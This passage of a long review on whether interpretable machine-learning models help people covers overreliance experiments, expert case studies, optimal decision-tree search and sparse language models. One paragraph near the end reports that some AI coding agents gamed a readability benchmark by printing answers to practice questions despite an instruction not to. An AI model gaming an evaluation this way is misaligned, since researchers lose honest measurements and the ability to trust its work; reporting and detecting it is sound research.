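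People who chose the first test made the mistake that Sokol and Vogt describe. The tree diagram was accurate, but it seems to have led people away from an answer they already had. The question may also have misled some of them, because it came with the details of a particular student or house. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people named the feature that mattered most for that student or house.

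About a third of the responses indicated confusion. In the education survey, confused people were much worse at predicting a model's answer, except when they had the random forest without SHAP, which came with the least information. People who were not confused did best with more information. This fits the overload account, but also suggests that the same display can overwhelm one reader and help another. However, the groups were small, and only 14 confused people had seen the random forest without SHAP.

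### Equivalent models that lead to different decisions

The apartment experiments could not show exactly how much a sensible person should have relied on the model. Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) tried to measure this in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*. Overreliance means following a model's prediction when the available information gives reason not to. To detect it, they accounted for participants' prior beliefs and compared their decisions with those of a rational person. They found that interpretable models can lead to overreliance, and that its extent varies between models that researchers would consider equally interpretable. They consider transparency currently counterproductive for getting people to rely on models appropriately.

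A related experiment shows how much the form of a model can matter. Suppose a bank checks for three warning signs, A, B and C, and refuses anyone who shows at least two. It could write this policy as a rule set that refuses applicants who show A and B, A and C, or B and C. It could also use a point score, with one point for each sign and a refusal at two points. Both forms would lead to the same decisions.

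Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman (2024), in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, gave people the same model as a point score and as a rule set. People relied more on the point score, but made more costly errors with it. When the researchers replaced the whole-number points with fractions, people behaved much as they did with the rule set. In the bank's case, the signs might count for 1.2, 1.1 and 1.4 points, again with a refusal at 2. The decisions would be the same, but the score looks more complicated.

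One explanation is that people trust a model more when it looks simple, and so check it less. If so, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about small models as well as large ones. No fuller account of either experiment seems to have appeared since 2024, so the size of these effects remains uncertain.

Small changes to a model's form can also make it easier to reason about. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total to a probability along an S-shaped curve, so an extra $1,000 of income changes the probability by different amounts for different applicants. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) replaces the curve with straight segments and reports that people answered questions about this model much more accurately than questions about logistic regression.

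Asking people which form of model they prefer may not identify the best one for everybody. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants saw models for loans and online fraud in four forms. With every form, they correctly answered at least 92% of questions about how a given condition affected the prediction. But finance and risk staff chose a simple directional rule in 57% of their assessments, while AI researchers chose a point score in 72% of theirs. Developers who choose the form they find most natural may choose the wrong one for their users.

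### Transparency and willingness to use a model

Advocates of interpretable models also hope that people will be more willing to use a model whose workings they can see. Many people avoid algorithms that predict better than they do, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people become more willing to use a model if they can adjust its predictions slightly.

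Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether transparency would have a similar effect. They asked 280 people to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, and paid a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. Participants could use the predictions of an additive model, which were off by about 80 bikes on average. Half the participants saw the model's six curves, which show how temperature, time of day and the other features affect demand, while the other half were shown nothing about how it worked.

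Some participants had to decide in advance whether to use the model for all 20 predictions. Its transparency made little difference to this choice:

| Condition | Chose to use the model |
|---|---|
| Curves visible | 63.9% |
| Curves hidden | 60.2% |
| Could adjust predictions by up to 50 bikes | 73.9% |
| Could not adjust predictions | 51.1% |

Only the ability to adjust the predictions had a statistically significant effect. People who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bikes compared with 116, but this difference could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large benefit from transparency, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

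It was also a weak test of what transparency can do. People saw the curves once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had studied them.

### Lay participants and short tasks

Defenders of interpretable models can reply that most of these participants were lay people who spent a few minutes on a task with no consequences. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, so nobody earned more by examining the formula. This matters if people consider whether an explanation is worth the effort, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) argues. That paper reports that explanations do reduce overreliance in some situations.

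*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) points out that experiments usually give people a long series of decisions, which could make them complacent. In the first three apartment experiments, the two unusual apartments always came last, after people had seen the model do reasonably well on ten others. But people who could not see the formula went through the same series, so complacency alone cannot explain why seeing it made things worse. Many real users, such as clerks with a pile of applications, also make one decision after another.

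Experienced professionals do not reliably benefit from interpretable models either. Bell's participants worked in the relevant fields, but their decisions about students and houses were hypothetical. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at a large fashion company, with employees who decide how many products to send to each store. They used either an interpretable model or an uninterpretable one that performed about equally well. When they felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the uninterpretable model and made better decisions with it. Technical training may not be enough either, since *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) found that interpretability tools made machine-learning practitioners less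 accurate.

The employees rejected good advice from a model they could see into, whereas people pricing apartments stuck too closely to a visible model when it was wrong. DeStefano and colleagues concluded from interviews that the employees overestimated how well they understood the model and overruled it for bad reasons. The comparison may not be entirely fair to the interpretable model, because the interviews also suggested that people trusted the uninterpretable one more when respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

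The reply is stronger for people who inspect a model before anyone uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could invent the three-bathroom apartment because they saw in the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They had expertise, time and a reason to look for a weakness, and with a black box they would have had to find it by trial and error. The participants, who had to price one apartment after another, mostly did not use the formula this way. None of these experiments had people look for a model's faults before it went into use, so they provide little evidence about how much transparency would help an auditor.

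## Interviews and case histories of experts

"Even experts" can refer to machine-learning experts, who know how programs learn trees and how to read them, or to subject experts, who know about the loans, patients or chess positions that a tree classifies. Interviews and case histories cover both groups doing work that resembles their own, sometimes for weeks. But they usually involve few people and rarely measure how well anyone understood a model.

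### Chess trees that were correct but opaque

Researchers had trouble reading learned trees almost as soon as they could produce them. In the late 1970s J. R. Quinlan developed ID3, a program that learns decision trees from examples, and applied it to chess endgames. With only a few pieces on the board, a computer can list every legal position and work out who wins, so there is no doubt about whether a tree is correct.

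Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, used ID3 to build a decision tree for each of two chess endgames, to decide whether White can win. In the first, White has a king and a pawn, Black has only a king, and it is Black's move. In the second, Black also has a rook, it is White's move, and the pawn is one step from promotion.

| Endgame | Legal positions | Size of the tree | Longest path |
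|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king | 83,622 | 79 nodes | 13 tests |
| King and pawn against king and rook | 209,718 | 82 nodes | 15 tests |

Both trees are correct for every position. ID3 can produce many correct trees, so Shapiro generated 128 for the first endgame and 50 for the second, and printed one of the smallest for each. The printed trees have about 40 leaves each, nearly four times as many as the largest tree in Piltaver's experiment.

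People who knew the endgames had helped choose the tests, such as whether the black king can capture the pawn at once, so a chess player could understand many of the tests individually. Shapiro still considered the trees opaque. Donald Michie, who led the project at Edinburgh, wrote in 1986 about a chess tree that was entirely correct but completely incomprehensible to chess experts.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Neither of Shapiro's two main experiments had chess players try to read the trees, so the verdict on these two trees is his own, and he was proposing a method to replace them. Two trees are also too few to show at what size the difficulty begins. The problem was not limited to trees, since Shapiro describes another model for the first endgame, a table of 48 rules that D. Beal produced in 1977, as completely opaque too.

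### A hierarchy of small trees

Shapiro wanted models that were "brain-compatible", meaning that a person can understand them and apply them mentally to any case. He also used Michie's term "human window" for the range of representations that people can work with. A list of all 83,622 positions would fall outside this window because nobody could memorize it. An instruction to check every possible line of play would also fall outside it, since some wins take 19 moves.

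He and Tim Niblett developed a remedy called structured induction. An expert divides the main question into smaller ones, and keeps dividing until a programmer can code each test directly. ID3 then learns a small tree for each question, starting with the lowest-level questions. Each finished tree gets a name and serves as a single test in the tree above it.

The model for the second endgame has nine trees on four levels. In plain words, the top one is:

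```
Can White capture the rook safely?
├─ yes: won
└─ no: Does Black control the square where the pawn promotes?
       ├─ yes: not won
       └─ no: Is it stalemate?
              ├─ yes: not won
              └─ no: Does Black have a good delayed skewer?
                     ├─ yes: not won
                     └─ no: Can Black delay the promotion in a simpler way?
                            ├─ yes: not won
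                            └─ no: won
```

(A skewer is an attack on a piece that has to move, exposing another piece behind it.) The last two questions are the names of other trees. A reader can find what counts as a simpler delay in that tree, whose questions cover threats such as checkmate and a double attack.

The hierarchy did not make the model smaller. Its six trees for the first endgame have 83 nodes in total, compared with 79 for the single tree. If the hierarchy was easier to read, it must be because of how it arranged the tests. Each small tree is a chain in which every test settles some positions and passes the rest to the next test, so a reader can check one tree without thinking about the others.

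Shapiro concluded that people can handle a tree if it is a chain of no more than about seven tests. He based this rule of thumb on his own work and did not measure how many tests a reader could follow. In the first endgame, his small tree for pawns on the edge of the board is a chain of ten tests.

He also found the small trees for the first endgame harder to understand than those for the second, although both sets were chains. For the first endgame, the team had often changed the definition of a test to correct a single error, which made the tests cumbersome and opaque, and so made even small trees hard to understand.

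### Repairing a model as evidence of understanding

Danny Kopec, a former Scottish chess champion, supplied positions to expose the second model's mistakes. After several rounds of correction, it was wrong about only 15 of the 209,718 positions. The program could print each question and its answer as it ran, and with this commentary the team fixed all 15 errors in two hours. Errors of similar subtlety had earlier taken about twenty times as long.

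Repairing a tree takes more understanding than following a path to a leaf, because someone has to find the faulty test and work out what it should have done. But the people who made the repairs had put about ten weeks of work into building the model, so their success does not show that a newcomer could do the same.

The commentary also raised the question of how much to tell the reader. For one position, the full version reported twelve facts about the board, while a shorter version kept only the four that affected the answer. Of the three versions he was shown, Kopec liked the shortest best. Shapiro noted that a reader with a slightly different rule in mind may think a fact is missing, even though the program's rule does not need it. Minimal sufficient explanations have the same drawback.

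### Quinlan's reason for simplifying trees

Quinlan came to see opacity as a general fault of learned trees. His *Simplifying Decision Trees* (1986, published as a journal article in 1987) observes that trees can be accurate and efficient but too complex for experts to understand. He doubted whether such structures deserved to be called knowledge "no matter how well they function". At the time, many researchers wanted to use learned trees in expert systems, programs that were supposed to explain their decisions to professionals, so a tree that professionals could not follow would defeat part of the purpose.

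Quinlan compared four ways to simplify a tree without making it less accurate. In *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees* (1987), he went further and turned the tree into a small set of if-then rules. The program takes the rules from the tree, generalizes them using the training cases, and then refines the set as a whole. The final rules were usually simpler than the original tree and more accurate on new cases.

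Simplifying a tree can improve its accuracy when some of its tests reflect chance patterns in the training data. The chess trees had no such tests, because ID3 had learned the trees from complete and correct information, so simplifying them could introduce errors. In one of Shapiro's small trees, leaving out two tests for special cases reduced the size from 17 nodes to 13, and the tree still classified 99.998% of the positions it covered correctly. He suggested that this might be worthwhile if people could then use the rule and deal with the exceptions separately.

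### Data scientists who trusted what they saw

Later researchers observed people whose job is to build models. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work. The researchers then built examples of these problems into a census dataset and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

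Eleven other data scientists from the company explored the data and a model. Six had an additive model, and five had a black box with the post-hoc method SHAP. The researchers asked questions related to each problem, and counted a problem as noticed if the data scientist showed any confusion or suspicion in answering, or asked for more testing.

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
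| Data from 1994 used to make predictions about the present | 10 of 11 |
| The same type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice, as two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Even by this generous standard, the average participant noticed only 2.5 of the six problems. Participants were still confident they understood the displays, rating themselves 5.6 out of 7.

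One participant accepted the effect of a data error even though a transparent model displayed it. The researchers had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as someone might do to fill in missing values. The additive model therefore predicted unusually high incomes at 38, and its curve for age had a spike there. The participant saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

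The curve showed the model accurately, and the participant read it correctly but didn't ask why people would suddenly earn more at 38. The members of the public who priced the apartment with three bathrooms made much the same mistake, but this participant worked with models.

Others relied on a tool's reputation. One participant admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were, but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason. But another became suspicious after realizing how easy the values were to misread, wanted to go back over every answer, and ended up hardly using the tool.

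Sessions like these help reveal how a failure happens, because researchers can hear the reasoning behind it, but eleven people from one company cannot show how common the failure is. Kaur and colleagues therefore surveyed 197 people with some machine learning experience. Participants again saw either the additive model or SHAP. For about half of them, the researchers scrambled the feature names in some displays, so that the least important features appeared most important.

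People who used the additive model read the displays more accurately than people who used SHAP and found the work less demanding. But few people in the survey could correctly describe what the displays showed, even though everyone had access to a tutorial.

Scrambling the names made people less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had the additive model, but it did not make them significantly more likely to voice suspicions, or less likely to call the model ready for use. Overall, about two-thirds rated the model as ready, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% thought it was not. Some made up stories to fit what they saw. One person said that widowed people probably earn more because they inherit assets.

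More experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with scrambled displays, so experience did help. The survey was open to anyone who rated their own experience at 3 out of 7 or higher, so its results describe a broad group of practitioners better than they describe leading specialists.

In the preregistered experiment from 2024, 119 practitioners were 17% less accurate about the data and the model when they had interpretability tools, and they spent only about a fifth as long on the task. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. This suggests why a display might do harm, since people may settle on an answer sooner with a clear picture than with a table of raw data.

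### What experts do differently

Kaur's group later compared 12 experts and 11 novices in data science by observing and interviewing them (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026, *From Curiosity to Caution*). Each person spent about an hour with data on Titanic passengers, a model that predicts who survived, and SHAP plots.

The experts started with the data. They asked what the model was for, formed hypotheses about it, and tested them by removing cases or combining related features. Many questioned the researchers' choices in building the model. When they reached the SHAP plots, they examined one of each kind, skimmed the rest, and often wrote their own code to check a result. They also wanted to know how the program had calculated the values.

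Novices moved quickly to the plots and studied them closely. They went back to the same plot several times and generally accepted what it showed. One novice thought the plots were more accurate than his or her own intuition.

The experts did not answer more accurately than the novices, even though their habits sound better. On ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, the experts got 74.2% right on average and the novices 80.9%. The difference could easily be due to chance, because there were so few people and scores varied so much within each group. But the study found no sign that expertise improved the scores, and the experts were just as confident as the novices.

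Naqvi and colleagues found that many of the experts formed an early impression and then stopped consulting the plots, so they missed unusual cases that novices noticed. Several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and used these oddities as a reason to ignore the plots. Only two experts recognized where the oddities came from and saw that the plots had helped reveal them.

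This contrasts with Piltaver's experiment, in which experts did much better than students on the harder questions. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of experts. Naqvi and colleagues classified people mainly by their score on a test of AI literacy, with interviews as a check, and nobody in the study was older than 30. Their experts knew more than the novices but did not have decades of practice.

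The first round of recruitment produced 400 people with high test scores, but interviews showed that most of them knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through more trusted channels. Surveys that identify experts only by an online test or self-description may include many people who are not experts.

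### Knowing the subject and knowing the model

Subject experts can fail because they understand the work well but not the program that does it. Shapiro retells a case from the Hoogovens steelworks, where productivity at a rolling mill fell sharply in 1975, to below that of plants with traditional controls, after the company installed an automated control system. An 18-month investigation found that the operators did not fully understand how the programs made decisions. They stood back until something was clearly going wrong and then intervened too late.

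The case shows how failing to understand a program can cause problems in practice, since an operator who cannot predict what it will do next does not know when to overrule it. But the operators were not reading a decision tree, and one mill is not enough to show how often this happens.

Experts also have trouble supplying rules. Shapiro points out that a specialist is paid to make good decisions and may be unable to explain how. The chess masters he consulted did not believe anyone could write down a complete set of rules for the second endgame. But Kopec could supply example positions, which exposed 23 errors in the model. Shapiro and two students, none of them strong chess players, had already divided the problem into parts.

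Research on memory suggests why this division might make the model easier for a chess master to read. In studies that Naqvi and colleagues review, chess experts remembered the positions of pieces much better than novices did, but lost this advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. Their skill depended on patterns they already knew. A single tree of 82 nodes may be like a random arrangement to a chess master, who knows what each test means but has never seen the tests in that order. A small tree about delayed skewers matches an idea the master already has.

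If this is right, skill in machine learning would not make up for the missing patterns, though it might help someone suspect an error in the data. None of these studies gave a large tree to someone with both kinds of expertise and measured what that person understood.

People can also gain expertise by working on one particular model. Shapiro knew nothing about the second endgame when he started. Yet the first version he and the students built was right about 99% of positions, before any chess master was involved. He reports that by the end he could discuss the endgame with Kopec as an equal.

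## Measurements of how large an accurate model must be

Shapiro made his chess trees readable by dividing the problem up by hand. Later researchers have tried to avoid large trees by having a program search for the smallest tree that predicts well. Whether this works depends on both the search method and the data, because small trees can't represent some patterns.

### Why standard programs grow large trees

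CART and similar programs are greedy, meaning they choose each test for its immediate benefit and never go back to change it. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that CART does not optimize any overall goal and uses rules of thumb to add and remove tests.

Suppose applicants fail to repay a loan when they show exactly one of two warning signs, A and B. If half of all applicants show each sign, independently of the other, neither sign alone predicts the outcome. A third feature, C, agrees with the outcome 60% of the time. A greedy program tests C first, because only C reduces the error immediately. It then has to test A and B on both sides of C, which takes seven tests and eight leaves. A program that looked further ahead would ignore C and classify every applicant correctly with three tests and four leaves.

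Pruning doesn't help with the tree that starts with C. CART prunes by replacing a test and everything below it with a single leaf, so it cannot remove C without also removing the useful tests on A and B.

### How a program finds the best small tree

Programs such as OSDT and GOSDT compare whole trees by the measure Rudin recommends, which adds a penalty for each leaf to the tree's errors. Some programs penalise each test instead, which favours the same trees because each extra test adds one leaf.

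Suppose a bank has records of 500 past loans and sets the penalty at 0.01, which is equivalent to five errors. At one point in the tree, 12 of the applicants who get that far did not repay, and the rest did. The program could stop there and predict repayment for all of them, or add another test:

| Choice | Errors | Penalty for the extra test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop with a leaf | 12 | 0 | 12 |
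| Test income | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Test debts | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Testing income would make the tree more accurate, but not by enough to justify the penalty. Testing debts improves accuracy enough to justify it, so the program keeps that test.

Checking every possible tree would take too long. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 5 × 10^18 ways to fill a full tree of depth four with tests. The programs therefore calculate the lowest total a branch could reach, and discard the branch if that total is too high. Upadhya and Cohen (2026) prove one such bound in *Literati*. If a leaf would make five errors or fewer, no test can improve on it, because a test adds five to the total even if it removes every error.

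A similar calculation can rule out a test before the program looks at what might come below it. Suppose a test leaves six of the 12 errors on each side. Each side then adds a penalty of at least five, since stopping there adds six and another test adds at least five. With the penalty of five for the first test, the total is at least 15. A leaf in place of that test would have a penalty of only 12, so the program can discard the test and everything below it.

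Rudin reports that programs can now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Proving that no better tree exists can take much longer. Using ordinary tests and limited to an hour per run, Upadhya and Cohen's program, Literati, completed the proof in every run at depth three but in only 37% of runs at depth six. Its proofs cover only the cut-off values it considered, at most 16 at each point in the tree.

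### Accuracy at different depths

Upadhya and Cohen compared Literati with CART and other programs on 24 datasets, including census records, mushrooms and steel faults. The table gives the average share of training cases that the trees classified correctly.

| Maximum depth | Most leaves possible | CART | Literati, one cut-off per test | Literati, up to three cut-offs per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
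| 3 | 8 | 79.6% | 83.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 82.7% | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 90.5% |
| 6 | 64 | 87.6% | 92.3% | 92.7% |

With ordinary tests, Literati's trees of depth four fitted the data almost as well as CART's trees of depth six, which can have four times as many leaves, so a better search can reduce the depth needed by about two levels. The accuracy of Literati's trees was still rising at depth six, but this is weak evidence that the data needed deeper trees, because extra tests can also fit chance patterns in the training cases.

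With a maximum depth of six, Literati averaged 90.6% accuracy on new cases and CART averaged 87.6%. Two optimal methods, ConTree and Branches, scored below CART, at 85.5% and 83.7% with the same 15 minutes of training, probably because they ran out of time or memory. The comparison did not include any black boxes, so it does not show how much accuracy people give up by limiting a tree to depth six.

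Upadhya and Cohen also measured accuracy against the number of leaves on five datasets. They found the largest savings on Avila, which involves matching handwriting from a medieval Bible to 12 copyists, and on Rice, which has two varieties of grain. Allowing two cut-offs per test reduced the number of leaves needed for the same training accuracy:

| Dataset | Leaves with one cut-off per test | Leaves with up to two cut-offs per test |
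|---|---|---|
| Avila | 35 | 25 |
| Rice | 40 | 20 |

But each test can be more complicated. A test with two cut-offs can check whether income is between $40,000 and $80,000, and send everyone outside that range down the other branch. The ordinary Rice tree has 39 tests with one cut-off each. The smaller one has 19 tests with up to 38 cut-offs in total, so a reader may have almost as many numbers to take in. For Avila, the number of cut-offs could rise from 34 to as many as 48.

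A range is easy to understand, and one test for a range may well be easier to read than two separate tests, but nobody seems to have checked this with readers. Until someone does, the number of leaves in these trees can't be compared directly with the number in Piltaver's experiment, where it predicted difficulty well.

### Depth 4 compared with depth 20

*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* compares CART trees limited to a depth of 4 with trees limited to a depth of 20, using 23 datasets from a standard benchmark. It measures the accuracy of the worst leaf, since someone might rely on any of the rules in a tree. It also measures the accuracy of a hybrid in which each leaf contains its own XGBoost model instead of a fixed prediction. XGBoost is a black box that adds up the outputs of many trees.

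| Average advantage of the shallower trees | Data with some categorical features | Numerical data only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the worst leaf | 20.5 percentage points | 24.4 percentage points |
| Accuracy of the hybrid | 1.7 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |

Neither measure is the accuracy of the tree by itself. A deep tree can have hundreds of leaves, many with only a few cases, so its worst leaf may be very inaccurate even if the tree as a whole predicts well. Small leaves also give each XGBoost model less data to learn from. The researchers ran this comparison without CART's usual pruning, which might have removed some of the worst leaves. The results are a good reason not to trust every rule in a deep, unpruned tree, but they don't show that a depth of four is enough for accurate predictions.

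The paper also reports results for shallow trees used alone. After the researchers merged neighbouring leaves with the same prediction, CART trees of depth four had about eight leaves on average, so people could probably read them. On the COMPAS re-offending data, a CART tree of this depth was right in just under 67% of cases, compared with just over 68% for XGBoost.

Across the whole benchmark, hybrids built on a tree of depth four came within about one percentage point of XGBoost. But the trees alone gave the same answer as the hybrids in only 62% of cases. On many of these datasets, much of the hybrid's accuracy apparently came from parts that people could not read.

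### Many equally good models

A small tree does so well on the COMPAS data partly because nobody can predict re-offending accurately from them. Even XGBoost was wrong in almost a third of cases. Rudin and Lesia Semenova argue that when outcomes are this hard to predict, a simple model can often match a complicated one.

In 2001 Leo Breiman, one of the creators of CART, wrote that accurate prediction generally requires complex models. He also observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that this effect undermines his claim about complexity, because if there are many good models, some are likely to be simple.

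*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large set of almost equally accurate models guarantees that a simpler accurate one exists. For example, suppose a curve with many bends predicts a borrower's risk of default from income. If small changes to the curve hardly affect its accuracy, nearby curves are almost as accurate. If there are enough of them, some will have fewer bends.

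Semenova and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain how noise leads to such a set:

1. Noise makes the outcomes of similar cases vary more. Two applicants with the same finances may have different luck, so that one repays and the other does not.
2. Models then do noticeably worse on new cases than on the training data.
3. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler type of model, such as shallower trees.
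4. Among these simpler models, a larger share perform about equally well, so there may be an even simpler one that is just as good.

The last step is the least obvious, and Semenova and colleagues support it with results from 19 datasets. The third step depends on the analyst, who will not find out that a simpler type of model works without trying it.

Rudin came to this view through practical work. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using repair records and data on electrical cables that went back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could understand the simpler model, so they could point out problems in the data, and correcting these made the predictions more accurate.

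She concludes that very small models perform about as well as black boxes on most noisy tabular data. By "simple" she means that a model fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. A sheet of paper can hold a tree with fifty tests, but the largest tree of reported size in the reading experiments had 15. Even if she is right about accuracy, some datasets may therefore lack an accurate tree that people have shown they can read.

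### Data that need larger models

The argument requires enough noise in the data and simple models that can come close to the complicated ones. Rudin accepts that image and language data often lack that noise. Whether a picture contains a chair, for example, is not a matter of chance. On such data, a more complicated model can keep improving, and neural networks do far better than simple models.

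Trees also have a problem with images and text, because each test usually uses only one feature, and one pixel reveals almost nothing about whether a picture contains a chair. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, give this as a reason that even large collections of trees do not outperform neural networks on images and language.

A pattern can also fail the second condition, as the lamp with ten switches does for trees that test one switch at a time. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that data with extremely few good models are easy to construct, although most real data in tables seem to have many.

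Interactions between features make some simple models inaccurate even when the data are noisy. On working days, for example, people rent the most bikes during the morning and evening commutes, but on days off they rent the most around midday. An additive model has only one curve for the time of day, so it averages the two patterns. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) fits separate curves for working days and days off, and does the same for other features that interact.

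For bike rentals, this removed 83% of the difference in error between the additive model and one that also has terms for several pairs of features. Across 24 datasets, the new models never did worse than additive ones and needed about eight extra curves on average. A reader can probably understand eight more curves, especially since each still shows the effect of one feature. This suggests that interactions in ordinary data are often much simpler than in the lamp example.

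### When small trees are guaranteed to exist

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask a more general question about patterns with no noise. Given a pattern and a set of permitted tests, can a shallow tree approximate the pattern however the data are distributed? They prove that there are only three possibilities:

- **No tree is good enough.** For some data, even the best trees are wrong in more than a certain share of cases, whatever their depth.
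- **Accurate trees exist, but no depth is always enough.** A tree can reach any accuracy short of perfection, but how deep it has to be depends on the data, with no general limit for a given accuracy.
- **One fixed depth is always enough.** The same maximum depth works for every level of accuracy and every distribution of the data.

They illustrate this with a disk, where the tree must classify points as inside or outside. If the tree can test points only against vertical lines, it cannot work, because points directly above one another always get the same answer. With straight lines at any angle, a tree can approximate the edge of the disk as closely as necessary, but it needs more and more lines as the data points get closer to the edge.

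If an empty ring surrounds the disk, a polygon drawn within the ring can separate the two groups perfectly. Eight straight lines are enough when the ring is one-tenth as wide as the disk's radius, but 23 are needed when it is one-hundredth as wide. The required depth stays fixed for a given ring, but it isn't necessarily small.

The rule that people repay when their savings exceed their debts belongs to the second group if each test in the tree compares one feature with one number. The tree then has to be deeper when more applicants have almost equal savings and debts. If a test can use the difference between savings and debts, the rule belongs to the third group.

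Surprisingly, there is nothing between the second and third possibilities. If a general limit on depth exists for each level of accuracy, then one fixed depth is enough for all of them, so the trees don't have to get deeper as accuracy improves. This holds when the permitted tests are simple in a technical sense, as straight lines and single-feature cut-offs are. For more flexible tests, the proof only guarantees that depth grows slowly, at most with the logarithm of 1 divided by the permitted error.

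The proof also shows why the fixed depth may be too large for a reader. Suppose that, for any data, some tree of depth d does better than guessing by a certain margin. Bressan and colleagues show that a fixed number of such trees, r, can then reach any required accuracy by majority vote. To combine them into one tree, they attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. This gives

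depth of the combined tree ≤ r × d.

Nine trees of depth three would produce a tree of depth 27, with up to 134 million leaves. A smaller tree may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one or provide a way to find it. Bressan and colleagues call the patterns in the third group "interpretable", but this means only that the tree's depth has a limit, and a tree within that limit could still be far too large for anyone to read.

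### Models that a language model can read

Even a small model may be hard to read if it prints its contents badly. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents invent models that would predict accurately and be easy for a language model to read. The agents repeatedly wrote, tested and revised the code, producing 467 models in nine runs.

To measure readability, the researchers gave GPT-4o the printed form of a model and asked it questions, such as what the model would predict, which feature mattered most, or which input would produce a given output. The readability score is the share of 157 questions that GPT-4o answered correctly. The coding agents had not seen any of these questions. The researchers also ranked all the models, along with 16 existing ones, by accuracy on 65 datasets. They scaled the average ranks from 0 to 1, with lower numbers for more accurate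 models.

| Model | Readability score | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| HingeEBM, written by an agent | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, written by an agent | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.69 | between 0.60 and 0.82 |
| HSTree, a decision tree with eight leaves | 0.66 | between 0.60 and 0.82 |

HingeEBM was almost as accurate as TabPFN and had four times its readability score. This is weaker evidence than it seems that an accurate model can also be readable, because HingeEBM prints one straight-line effect for each feature, while its predictor can use nonlinear effects. The printed equation is therefore much like a post-hoc explanation, and can be wrong about some cases. Of the ten models that the researchers examined closely, eight had a display that the agents had designed separately from the predictor.

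Some agents also cheated. They had access to 43 practice questions, and some of their models printed the answers to these, despite an instruction not to. The researchers detected this because those models did much worse on the 157 new questions.

The scores are useful for choosing models that AI systems will read. Four AI data-analysis systems produced better analyses when they could use the new models, and the scores changed little when other language models answered the questions. But people may not find the same models easy to read. A language model can process a long table of numbers that a person would want to see as a curve. Arithmetic may also be easier for it. GPT-4o scored about the same on linear regression as on the small tree, whereas Friedler's participants did much better with trees than with logistic regression. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures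 readability for people, and they did not test it with people.

### Language models with sparse internals

Researchers have also tried to make language models readable by limiting their size. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the models' internal connections to zero. In the sparsest, only about one connection in 1,000 remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it, and these parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The part that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text has 12 components and nine connections. Another, which tracks whether one list is inside another, has seven components and four connections. The researchers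 understood this second part well enough to correctly predict that the model would make mistakes on long lists. They needed roughly a day to work out each part they studied closely, and they had chosen tasks that looked easy to explain.

Removing more connections makes a model easier to read but, at a fixed total size, less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of remaining connections. They also say that these models are extremely inefficient to train and use, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial fraction of the remaining connections make sense individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. This is progress towards what Lipton called decomposability,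 but a model with millions of connections is still much too large for anyone to simulate as a whole.

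## Experiments on how much of a model to show

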